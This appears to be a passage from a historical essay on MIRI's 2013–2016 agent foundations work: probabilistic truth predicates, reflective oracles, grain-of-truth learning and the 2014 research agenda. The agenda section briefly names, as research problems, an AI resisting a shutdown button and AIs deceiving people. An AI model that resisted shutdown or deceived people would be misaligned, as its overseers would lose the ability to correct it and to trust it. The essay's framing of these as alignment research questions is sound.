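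### A language that describes its own probabilities

Tarski's theorem rules out a language that contains its own truth predicate. One standard response is a tower of languages, each of which defines truth only for the languages below it. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. But then many useful self-referential statements lose their truth values along with the liar sentence, and the language can't express which statements these are. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) replaces truth values with probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists its authors as Christiano (University of California, Berkeley), Yudkowsky (MIRI), and Herreshoff and Bárász (both at Google).

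The construction starts from a theory T, such as the axioms of set theory, and adds a symbol Pr to its language. A function P assigns a number to every sentence of the enlarged language, and Pr is meant to stand for P. P must be coherent. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains this condition using models, which are mathematical structures in which T's axioms hold. P is coherent if weight can be spread over the models so that P(φ) is the total weight of those in which φ is true. Theorems of T then have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

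Coherence alone doesn't connect Pr to P. A coherent function could assign probability 1 to φ and probability 0 to "φ has probability 1". The obvious extra requirement is that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent function meets it. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, or "my probability is below 1".

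1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By the left-to-right half of the requirement, "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1.
2. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. So P(G) = 1.
3. Since P(G) = 1, the equivalent sentence "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1 too.
4. By the right-to-left half, P(G) < 1, which contradicts line 2.

Christiano and his co-authors kept only the left-to-right half:

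> **Reflection principle.** For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Lines 1 to 3 still hold, but line 4 no longer follows. So P assigns probability 1 to G and also to the false statement that G's probability is below 1. But the error is smaller than any positive fraction, because P also assigns probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) > 0.999", and to the same statement with any other number below 1.

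Other thresholds work similarly. The sentence "my probability is below 30%" must have a probability of exactly 30%. In Yudkowsky's informal description, the system is certain that this probability is extremely close to 30%, and it assigns about a 30% chance to the probability being slightly below 30% and a 70% chance to it being slightly above.

The proof that such a function exists uses Kakutani's theorem, in a version that allows infinitely many dimensions.

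1. Treat each coherent function as a point with one coordinate, between 0 and 1, for every sentence. If T is consistent, these points form a non-empty, convex and compact region (compactness is the counterpart of "closed and bounded" here).
2. For any function Q in the region, list every true statement of the form a < Q(φ) < b, and write Pr in place of Q.
3. Let f(Q) be the set of functions in the region that assign probability 1 to everything on Q's list. This set isn't empty, because interpreting Pr as Q makes the whole list true. It is convex, because a mixture of two functions that are certain of the list is also certain of it.
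4. If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, the same is true for every function close enough to Q. So when a sequence of inputs and their chosen outputs converge, the limiting output belongs to the set for the limiting input.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to f(P). This P assigns probability 1 to every statement on its own list, as the reflection principle requires.

Line 4 shows why the language has to describe itself slightly imprecisely. If the lists contained exact statements, such as Q(φ) = ½, those statements could be false for functions very close to Q, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

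### Why the Löbian obstacle remained

When MIRI (2013) announced its spring workshops, it wrote that the result suggested a similar way around Löb's theorem, but that nobody had explored this yet. Turning the suggestion into an agent proved hard.

The reflection principle is about how well P describes its own probabilities. An agent that approves a successor needs a principle about trust: it has to get from "my successor thinks φ is 99% likely" to being about 99% confident of φ. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this kind for people's future beliefs. Applied to present beliefs, it is

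P(φ | Pr(⌜φ⌝) = a) = a,

whenever the condition after the bar has a positive probability. Van Fraassen thought that this present-tense version should be uncontroversial. But Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, proved that it contradicts the ordinary laws of probability in a language with self-reference.

The proof uses G again. If "G has probability 1" had a positive probability, then conditional on it G would have probability 1 by van Fraassen's rule. But G is false under that condition, so "G has probability 1" must have probability 0. That statement is equivalent to the negation of G, so G has probability 1. The proof has now established "G has probability 1" as a theorem, and theorems have probability 1, so the statement must have probability 1 as well as 0. Catrin Campbell-Moore, then a logician in Munich, had already shown that the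 rule also fails if it uses ranges of values instead of the exact number a. These proofs do not exclude rules that tolerate small errors, but someone would have to find one strong enough for an agent to use.

P also can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. If it did, lines 1 and 2 of the argument about G could be carried out inside the theory, so P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, and hence to G being false, which contradicts P(G) = 1. An agent with these probabilities can't be certain that its own way of forming beliefs is reflective, so it can't be certain of this for a successor that works the same way.

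Yudkowsky had also asked for a computable version, but no computable function can be coherent over a theory as strong as PA. If a computable P were coherent, a program could compute P(φ) more and more precisely until it ruled out either 0 or 1. This would sort all sentences into two groups, with the provable ones in one and the refutable ones in the other, which no algorithm can do.

The next best thing is a function that a program can approximate with a series of guesses that eventually settle, although the program can never detect that they have settled. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a 2015 post that includes work by Sam Eisenstat, describes such a function. It borrows the "playing chicken" rule from Slepnev's and Nesov's decision theory. The procedure searches for a proof that its probabilities won't behave in some particular way, and if it finds one, it makes them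 behave that way. A consistent theory therefore can't rule out any finite pattern of behaviour, which makes the fixed-point argument work. For the same reason, the theory can prove very little about the distribution, and the post acknowledges that this weakens its main potential use, in agents that reason about themselves.

Christiano was less bothered by this, since an agent could learn about the distribution by observing it. He thought the key next step was to find a reflective distribution that gives its own reflection principle positive probability, which would require a weaker principle. A proof posted that December used expected values instead of probabilities to get a distribution that is certain of its own reflectivity, in a weaker sense. Neither post described a self-modifying agent.

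The five-and-ten problem also came back. When Fallenstein tried to combine the reflection principle with updateless decision theory, the principle gave almost no information about actions the agent doesn't take, because these have probability 0. So a reflective agent could still turn down the better option.

### What mathematicians and logicians made of it

The draft got more attention from mathematicians than MIRI's work usually did. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, wrote about it on Google+ and then at greater length on his blog. A LessWrong commenter wrote that the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers seemed interested too, and that the result made MIRI more likely to attract good mathematicians. Another commenter wrote that they had never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically noteworthy, but that it wasn't obvious the paper had much to do with AI safety.

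Readers also found mistakes. The main theorem as first printed covered only sentences without the new symbol, which made it trivial, although the proof covered all sentences. Readers of the walkthrough noticed that the paper's three axioms for coherence didn't guarantee that "p and q" has the same probability as "q and p", and worked out a small change that fixes this.

Christiano presented the work at Harvard in October 2013, in the Logic at Harvard series, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). *Results from MIRI's December workshop* directs readers to Baez's introduction to the themes of the December 2013 workshop.

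The paper's academic readership was small and specialised. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, published in the *Review of Symbolic Logic*, Campbell-Moore (2015) credited Christiano and his co-authors with showing that the laws of probability are compatible with an approximate kind of introspection. But she objected that their function badly fails the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that *some* number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it.

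The sentence G illustrates the failure. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that G's probability is below 1, and therefore also to the claim that G's probability is below 1 − 1/n for some n. Yet for each particular n, P assigns probability 0 to the claim that G's probability is below 1 − 1/n.

Campbell-Moore's own theory satisfies a version of the condition, but it gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, and it needs a separate truth predicate to state introspection consistently. Cieśliński and colleagues tried to keep exact probabilities and add a rule much like the Gaifman condition. Their theory is consistent, but it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves that each particular number lacks it. They consider this defect almost as bad as inconsistency. So the weakness Campbell-Moore found is hard to avoid without giving up something else.

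Both papers cite the 2013 paper as an unpublished manuscript. Cieśliński and colleagues cite it for the point that exact introspection principles quickly lead to inconsistency.

### From a truth predicate to an oracle

Fallenstein wanted to use the same mathematics to describe agents that reason about each other. The standard model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, updates on what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI isn't computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain another AIXI.

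*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) argued that this problem affects any perfect Bayesian agent. Such an agent may be unsure which possible world it lives in, but it is supposed to know everything that happens in each one, including its own actions. If it could look up its own future action, it could then do the opposite.

Game theory already had a way around this. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Neither can settle on heads or tails, because an opponent who foresaw the choice would exploit it. But if both players flip fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium, and every game with finitely many players and options has at least one if players can randomise.

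Fallenstein's version used the language of set theory. In the comments, Christiano recalled a simpler presentation in terms of programs, which he had discussed with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Jessica Taylor that April. He had forgotten about it until he read the post and searched his old emails. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano developed this presentation in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), and a version of the paper appeared in the proceedings of a logic workshop in Taipei. Fallenstein and Taylor were at MIRI, and Christiano was still at Berkeley.

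An oracle is an imaginary device that answers programs' questions, like the one Slepnev's 2011 agent used. Let M be a program that can flip coins and consult an oracle O, and that finishes with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1. A query (M, p), where p is a rational number from 0 to 1, is the question of whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p.

An oracle O is **reflective** if, for every query (M, p), it answers "yes" with certainty when M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and "no" with certainty when M returns 1 with probability less than p.

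If the probability is exactly p, O can answer "yes" with any probability. M's own probability depends on O's answers, because M consults O. Repeated calls are independent, even for the same query.

A program L designed to contradict the oracle submits the query (L, ½), then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability x, then L returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

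- If x were above ½, L would return 1 less than half the time. The oracle would have to answer "no" with certainty, and x would be 0.
- If x were below ½, L would return 1 more than half the time, and x would have to be 1.

That leaves x = ½. L then returns 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer at random. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of ½, the same reasoning gives x = 0.1, and L returns 1 with probability 0.9.

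A program could also repeat the query 1,001 times and contradict the majority answer, but random answers would still be consistent. The chance of a "yes" majority rises steeply near x = ½, but it rises continuously and is exactly ½ at x = ½. A paradox would require a sudden jump, which no program that makes a limited number of calls can produce.

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use two infinite tables. One gives the probability of a "yes" to each query. The other gives each program's probability of returning 1. The tables have to agree with each other as follows:

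1. The answer to (M, p) has probability 1 if M's entry is above p, probability 0 if it is below p, and any probability if it equals p.
2. A program's entry equals its entry one step later, treating a partly run program as a new program. If the step is a coin flip or a call to the oracle, the entry is the average for the two possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities.

Because rule 1 leaves a free choice, the rules define a set-valued function that maps each pair of tables to the set of pairs that may replace it. Kakutani's theorem shows that some pair is among its own permitted replacements, and the table of answers in that pair describes a reflective oracle. The argument also covers programs that may run forever. For these, the oracle must answer "yes" if the program returns 1 with probability above p, and "no" if it returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise, any answer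 is allowed.

### How Nash equilibrium follows

An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, needs only one query. Suppose its utilities range from 0 to 1, and let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities of the two actions according to its model of the world. The agent constructs a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

which is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better on average. The agent submits the query (E, ½) and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". For example, if action 0 has utility 1 and action 1 has utility 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers "no" and the agent correctly takes action 0. An agent with more options can compare them two at a time.

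E runs the agent's model of the world. That model can include other agents that consult the oracle about their own models, which may include the first agent. Simulating all of this directly could go on forever, but each agent makes only one call to the oracle and then stops.

Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, where action 1 is heads, the winner gets a utility of 1, and the loser gets 0. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads.

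1. Heads wins for the first player with probability q, and tails with probability 1 − q. Its program E therefore returns 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q.
2. So the first player chooses heads if q > ½ and tails if q < ½. If q = ½, the oracle's answer can be random.
3. The second player wants the choices to differ, so by the same calculation its program returns 1 with probability 1 − p. It chooses heads if p < ½ and tails if p > ½.
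4. If q were above ½, p would be 1 and then q would be 0. If q were below ½, p would be 0 and then q would be 1. So q = ½.
5. If p were anything other than ½, q would be 0 or 1. So p = ½ as well.

Both players choose at random, although their decision rule includes no random step. The randomness comes from the oracle, which has to randomise because otherwise its answers would be contradictory.

In general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes them play it. Fallenstein and colleagues presented this as a foundation for game theory that treats players as an ordinary part of the world, like rocks or clouds, and need not list them separately.

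The agents follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by replacing the agent's output in the model and leaving everything else alone. This avoids the five-and-ten problem because the agent doesn't have to reason from a false assumption about its own choice. However, somebody has to supply a model that specifies what each replacement would cause. Causal decision theory also makes the agents worse at cooperating than FairBot. Slepnev asked in 2014 whether two of them would defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and Fallenstein answered that they would, but denied that this was desirable.

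### Agents that have to learn about each other

So far, the players have an accurate model of the game and of each other, which in reality they would have to learn. Suppose two players meet repeatedly. Each starts with a list of strategies the other might be using, gives each strategy a prior probability, updates on what it sees and plays the best response. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that the players' predictions become accurate, and their play approaches equilibrium, as long as each gives the other's actual strategy a positive prior probability, a condition called a grain of truth.

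Even a tiny grain of truth is enough for a player to learn to predict the other's moves. In a game with two moves, if the true strategy has prior probability w, the expected sum of a player's squared prediction errors over the whole infinite game is at most ½ ln(1/w). For a prior of one in a million, this bound is about 7.

It is much harder to find a list that contains the strategies of the players who use it. Suppose both players of matching pennies consider only "always heads" and "always tails". The first player's best response is to watch one round and then copy what the opponent did, which isn't on the list. Adding it changes the best response again, usually to something more complicated. Allowing all computable strategies doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to this list isn't computable. Other game theorists proved several results about how hard this condition is to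 meet.

Reflective oracles make it possible to have a list of strategies that includes the player's own. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), the list consists of everything that a program can do with access to one particular reflective oracle, including all computable strategies. A Bayesian player has to average the predictions of every program on the list. The oracle can answer questions about exactly these programs, including ones that might never finish, so a program with access to the oracle can do the player's calculation, and the player's strategy is on the list. Fallenstein and colleagues had pointed to this possibility in 2015, when they suggested a predictor that could be part of the environment it predicts.

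The construction gives a version of AIXI whose environment can include other AIXIs. However, a Bayesian agent that accurately predicts what happens can still make bad decisions, because it may never try an action that it wrongly believes to be bad. Leike and colleagues addressed this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This randomness makes the agent explore enough to learn about any environment on the list. If every agent does this, for any positive number ε, their strategies approach a state in which none could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

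The result gives no bound on how long this takes. No computer can run these agents. A computer can approximate a reflective oracle with guesses that eventually settle, but there is no general way to know when they have settled. The agents also have to weigh infinitely many programs, as AIXI does.

A less obvious limitation is that all the agents use the same oracle. Two drivers who each choose a side of the road, and want to choose the same one, have three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both flip a coin. Each equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle, and the definition doesn't favour any of them. In his questions about the 2014 post, Slepnev asked whether bargaining problems would be "outsourced" to the oracle, and Fallenstein agreed that the choice of equilibrium would be. Two agents built separately with different oracles could each be wrong about which side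 the other will choose. The theorems don't cover this case, which separately designed AI systems would face.

### Reflective oracles at Google

For several years, reflective oracles mainly interested people who studied AIXI. Leike had been Hutter's doctoral student at the Australian National University. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to the grain of truth problem and extended the solution to cover games whose rules the players know and games whose rules they have to learn.

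The most ambitious use of reflective oracles so far is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). Most of its 13 authors belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, though some also hold posts at Mila, ETH Zürich and other institutions, and Hutter is at Google DeepMind. None lists MIRI as an affiliation. They call reflective oracles a "landmark mathematical construction" and cite the 2015 paper and the grain of truth solution among the work they build on.

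They start from a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The standard methods improve behaviour that worked in the past and assume that the environment will stay the same. This assumption fails when the environment contains other systems that are also learning. An agent predicting them must account for their predictions of it, which depend in turn on its predictions of them, and so on without end. With a grain of truth, the agents' predictions about each other can all be accurate at once. Reflective oracles provide a grain of truth while allowing the agents to consider every computable possibility.

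AIXI and its reflective versions predict how the environment will respond to their actions, but treat the choice of action as something outside the world. The agents proposed by Meulemans and colleagues have beliefs about whole "universes" that include themselves, and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent's actions are then evidence about what similar agents will do.

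This leads to a different decision theory. The 2015 agents evaluate an action by what it would cause, whereas the new agents evaluate it by what they should expect to happen given that they take it. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier for programs, and believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability r. Cooperating is then worth 2r on average and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better if r is above ¾. An agent facing an exact copy of itself has r = 1 and cooperates, while the 2015 agents would defect.

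FairBot reaches the same outcome by reading its opponent's code. The new agents don't need to see code, but they need a reason to think others resemble them. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses provides this reason, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that such a prior always makes an agent's behaviour carry some information about its environment. That alone doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the correlation could be too weak. With these payoffs, an agent that thinks its opponent will match it 70% of the time still defects.

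The agents also converge to a different kind of equilibrium, which the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with others' choices. This is a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium because an agent can keep a mistaken belief about an action it never takes, much as in the five-and-ten problem.

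Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as an idealised model of current AI systems built on foundation models, which learn to predict actions and observations together. The ideal agents depend on an oracle that no computer can implement, so the theorems don't apply directly to these systems. But Google researchers are now studying how an agent should reason about others like itself for practical reasons, and they are using a tool that came out of MIRI's attempt to get around Tarski's theorem.

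## 2013 to 2016: how separate results became an organised program

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a Californian education organisation, and agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. The following month it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan, and the new name had the advantage of being vague.

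The institute had also moved its courses on rational thinking to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In a strategy statement that April, MIRI (2013) wrote that it had gone from doing three things to doing only research. Within research, it gave priority to mathematics.

### Why mathematics came first

MIRI's aim was "Friendly AI", its term for an AI with humane values that stays stable as it improves itself. It classed open questions as mathematics if they could be stated precisely, like the Löbian obstacle, and as philosophy if nobody knew how to do so, like the question of how to work out what people would want on reflection. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophical questions into mathematical ones, as Claude Shannon had done for information in the 1940s. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) described a further stage, in which mathematical problems become engineering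 problems.

MIRI started with mathematics mostly for practical reasons. Few people knew enough to do good work on AI strategy or the philosophical questions, so it was hard to hire people for that work. A mathematician could understand a well-stated problem quickly, and might work on it without believing that it mattered for AI. MIRI gave the example of Timothy Gowers, who had commented on the draft about probabilistic truth within hours of its release.

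Muehlhauser gave further reasons at the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he thought technical problems attracted cleverer people, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He also expected to learn things about strategy that nobody could learn without trying to design a safe system.

These are good reasons to expect progress and recruits from mathematics. They say little about whether the resulting theorems would make an AI safer.

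### From workshops to a staff

The November 2012 workshop on probabilistic logic lasted eight days and had four participants: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Bárász. MIRI found it surprisingly productive and planned more, at about $5,000 each. MIRI was less hurried about hiring, partly because of money and partly because it wanted to find out cheaply which people and formats produced results.

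Twelve people came to the second workshop in April 2013, including Fallenstein, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, who was also at Oxford. Four more workshops followed between July and December. MIRI's *7 New Technical Reports and a New Paper* (2013) lists the results of the December meeting, which Baez attended. The reports include Yudkowsky's note on the procrastination paradox and one by Fallenstein on an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent.

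Most participants were volunteers with other jobs. When MIRI (2014) announced its seventh workshop, planned for May 2014, Yudkowsky was the only one of the nine participants who worked at MIRI. Soares was at Google, Fallenstein at Bristol and Patrick LaVictoire at the University of Wisconsin. All three later joined the staff, and Soares and Fallenstein did so in time to write MIRI's 2014 research agenda. Jessica Taylor joined in 2015.

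MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 13 people at the November 2016 workshop, six of them MIRI staff: Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Scott Garrabrant and Ryan Carey. Soares had replaced Muehlhauser as executive director in June 2015.

MIRI's budget also grew. Its *March Newsletter* (2013) reported that a winter fundraiser had brought in $230,000 for the year ahead. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent $1.65 million and took in about $1.6 million in 2015, and expected to spend up to $2 million in 2016. Soares said that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and operations staff.

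### Teaching newcomers logic

Most people who wanted to help didn't know enough logic. In early 2013 Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, published a list of subjects to study, with textbooks and university courses for each. Volunteers formed local reading and research groups called MIRIx. From 2015, MIRI and CFAR ran a summer program for prospective researchers.

*MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes one day at a local group. Four people discussed three papers on assigning probabilities to logical statements, spending most of their time on one by Christiano. The papers drew on computability theory, information theory and a branch of optimisation, but Eisenstat thought first-order logic was the most important thing to learn.

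In March 2015 MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website where researchers could post partial results and comment on each other's work. Eisenstat's work on self-reflective probability distributions appeared there the same year. Eisenstat, who had come to research through a reading group, also attended the November 2016 workshop.

Some people in the community doubted that logic was the right way to bring in newcomers, and they argued about it in the comments on Yudkowsky's June 2013 announcement of the tiling draft. One worry was that people interested in AI safety would leave for something that felt more real if MIRI had no technical problems to offer them. A commenter wrote that this sounded like their own decision, two years earlier, to finish a doctorate.

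Sinick, the mathematician who had compared self-improving AI to the Chinese economy, thought logic was a poor remedy because it was far removed from the work that safe AI would eventually need. If he was right, people who took up MIRI's problems would drift away from AI safety without noticing. He also gave little weight to several clever people finding the work important. They might like the mathematics, enjoy belonging to a group, or see no other way to reduce the risk. He wasn't worried about losing people in the meantime, since he expected others to take up AI safety on their own as advanced AI came closer.

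One reply was that a self-improving machine has to understand reasoning, including its own, and that logic is the formal study of reasoning. Sinick answered that people reason without mathematical logic. At the October meeting, Steinhardt raised the related concern that mathematicians might not have the best skills for the job. MIRI's later hires show that logic problems could attract researchers, but they don't resolve Sinick's doubt that those researchers would be working on the right thing.

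### The 2014 agenda

By late 2014 there were enough results to need organising. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) started from three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, making one that helps its programmers correct their mistakes, and specifying good goals. They divided these into six topics. The first four in the table make up "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), where they saw the most questions that people could already work on.

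| Topic | Main question | Where self-reference comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it? | The agent's own computation is part of what it has to model. |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a program did something that it won't in fact do? | The agent reasons about its own output, and about copies of itself. |
| Logical uncertainty | How should one reason about facts that one hasn't had time to work out? | These facts include the results of the agent's own calculations. |
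| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than it is? | The successor reasons in the same way, which leads to the Löbian obstacle. |
| Error tolerance | How can an agent be made to accept correction? | The agent has to treat its own design as possibly flawed. |
| Value specification | How can an agent learn what people want? | Hardly at all, though the people are part of the same world as the agent. |

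The first topic grew out of a limitation of AIXI and of Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction, on which Hutter based AIXI. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, like AIXI, favours simple environments but is not part of any environment it considers. A predictor that is part of its environment should consider only environments that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein asked which environments those are, what "simple" should mean for them, and how to score the predictor, but they did not yet have answers.

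A second difficulty with world-models is unrelated to self-reference. Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and its designers define diamond by its arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent's best model of the world is a program that simulates quantum physics, pursuing this goal requires a way to identify the carbon atoms in that program.

In decision theory, the agenda builds on the programs that use proofs to cooperate. An agent that plays against a copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice, but Soares and Fallenstein asked what counts as a copy. The opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time.

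"Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty" illustrates logical uncertainty with a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance, since it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. Because Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, a reasoner also needs starting probabilities for all the consistent ways of settling them. Hutter and others had proposed starting probabilities with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved that no program can approximate them.

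The last two topics, error tolerance and value specification, have less to do with logic. The main problem in error tolerance is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no reason to press the button itself or to stop people from pressing it. The example for value specification is an agent trained on scenes labelled good or bad. If all the good scenes contain happy people, the agent may conclude that smiling mechanical dolls are just as good. It would need to notice that its examples don't show whether the dolls count, and ask.

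### The case for starting early

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that superhuman AI might be decades away and that nobody knew how it would work. They argued that one could be confident in such a system only after understanding exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why that system should be expected to solve it. Of these, only the problem can be studied before the system exists.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated their aim with computer chess, as Yudkowsky had in 2013. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine could solve an algebra problem because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position doesn't dictate the next move. In 1950 Shannon described the ideal player, which searches the whole tree of possible games. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence.

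Soares and Fallenstein used four tests to choose topics for the agenda. Researchers had to be able to make progress immediately, few others could be working on the topic already, and the results had to help with making AI safe in particular. The topic also had to be one that people couldn't safely leave to an AI. An AI could safely improve its own vision, for example, but people couldn't rely on it to work out how to stop AIs from deceiving them. The agenda leaves out program verification, which Soares and Fallenstein considered crucial, because many researchers were already studying it.

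Decision theory and logical uncertainty fit the third test least well, since progress on them might help people build powerful AI of any kind. Soares and Fallenstein conceded this but expected the theory to help safety more. Engineers could perhaps build a powerful system with methods they barely understood, but without a theory they could judge its safety only by intuition.

If powerful AI does come from poorly understood methods, the theory of ideal reasoning can help evaluate them only after someone connects it to those methods, and nobody had yet done so. Muehlhauser had said in 2013 that the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but he and Yudkowsky hoped for a system designed for safety from the start. Yudkowsky was willing to include parts produced by machine learning, such as a vision system, as long as they supplied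 information and didn't control how the AI changed itself. He was much more pessimistic about making a finished system safe.

### Putting self-trust into a proof assistant

One result did become working software. At a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving in Nanjing, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, presented *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a formal system strong enough for most ordinary mathematics. Fallenstein and Kumar worked with HOL4, one of several proof assistants that use it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof that a person or another program supplies.

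They implemented the step that the Löbian obstacle blocks, from "φ is provable in HOL" to φ itself. It works roughly like this:

1. Assume that a certain very large infinite set exists. HOL can't prove this.
2. Use the set to construct, inside HOL, a model in which all of HOL's axioms hold.
3. For the particular sentence φ, have the software generate a proof that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it.
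4. Since HOL's rules lead only to sentences that hold in the model, a provable φ is true there. By step 3, φ is true outside as well.

Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the system that trusts the proof has an extra assumption that the proof may not use. PA+1 can trust PA for the same reason. One assumption therefore provides only one level of trust. Fallenstein and Kumar also showed how to extend the method with an infinite series of such assumptions. This extension, called model polymorphism, is meant for verifying systems that replace themselves. The unspecified number κ served the same purpose in the tiling draft.

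The software supplies one component that a proof-based, self-modifying system would need, in a form that a computer can check. It isn't an agent and doesn't rewrite itself. Of the results that Open Philanthropy examined in 2016, it was the only one that clearly impressed the reviewer.

### Whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself

Wei Dai had objected to the institute's plans since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he argued that MIRI planned around 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI, and that people could have seen at the time that this was a bad idea. He reasoned that a small team might miss some hidden danger. A team careful enough to realise this would never switch the AI on, which would make the project pointless, while a team that switched it on anyway would be reckless. One commenter replied that the plan's supporters had also thought it very bad,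 but better than the alternatives.

There is good evidence that Yudkowsky, at least, took the idea of building an AI seriously. Muehlhauser's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (MIRI, 2013) reports that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a functional equivalent, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should try, and in early 2013 they compromised on a mission statement that listed research, raising awareness and giving advice, followed by "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

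Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that October that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He doubted that MIRI could bring a set of results to an unrelated AI project 30 years later and make its system safe. But he said the work didn't have to happen in "MIRI's basement", as long as whoever did it was concerned enough about safety from the start.

For 2016, both sides rely mostly on memory. Dai could find no clear retraction of the earlier plan, and he recalled Taylor telling him, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. On the other side, a participant in the 2025 discussion had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. This participant remembered that the plan was nearly always to make technical progress, build up a public research field and help important decision-makers think more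 clearly. After rereading old discussions, though, the same person accepted that some people had once argued for simply building the AI.

According to a third recollection, which falls between the other two, MIRI deliberately gave up around 2016 on building an AI that would act on humanity's considered values. It aimed instead for a more limited AI that could do enough science and engineering to stabilise the world while people worked on the rest. If so, MIRI changed what it planned to build but did not decide to leave the building to others.

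Dai's claim is therefore well supported for 2013, if "plan" includes a project run by a close ally, but much less so for 2016. The published research can't settle the question, because a team that wanted to build an AI and a team that wanted to advise others would both have begun with the same theory.

### A second agenda for machine learning

In May 2016 MIRI announced that part of its staff would study how to build safe systems descended from current machine learning, while the rest continued with the 2014 agenda. Taylor led the new work and, with Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch, set out its research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

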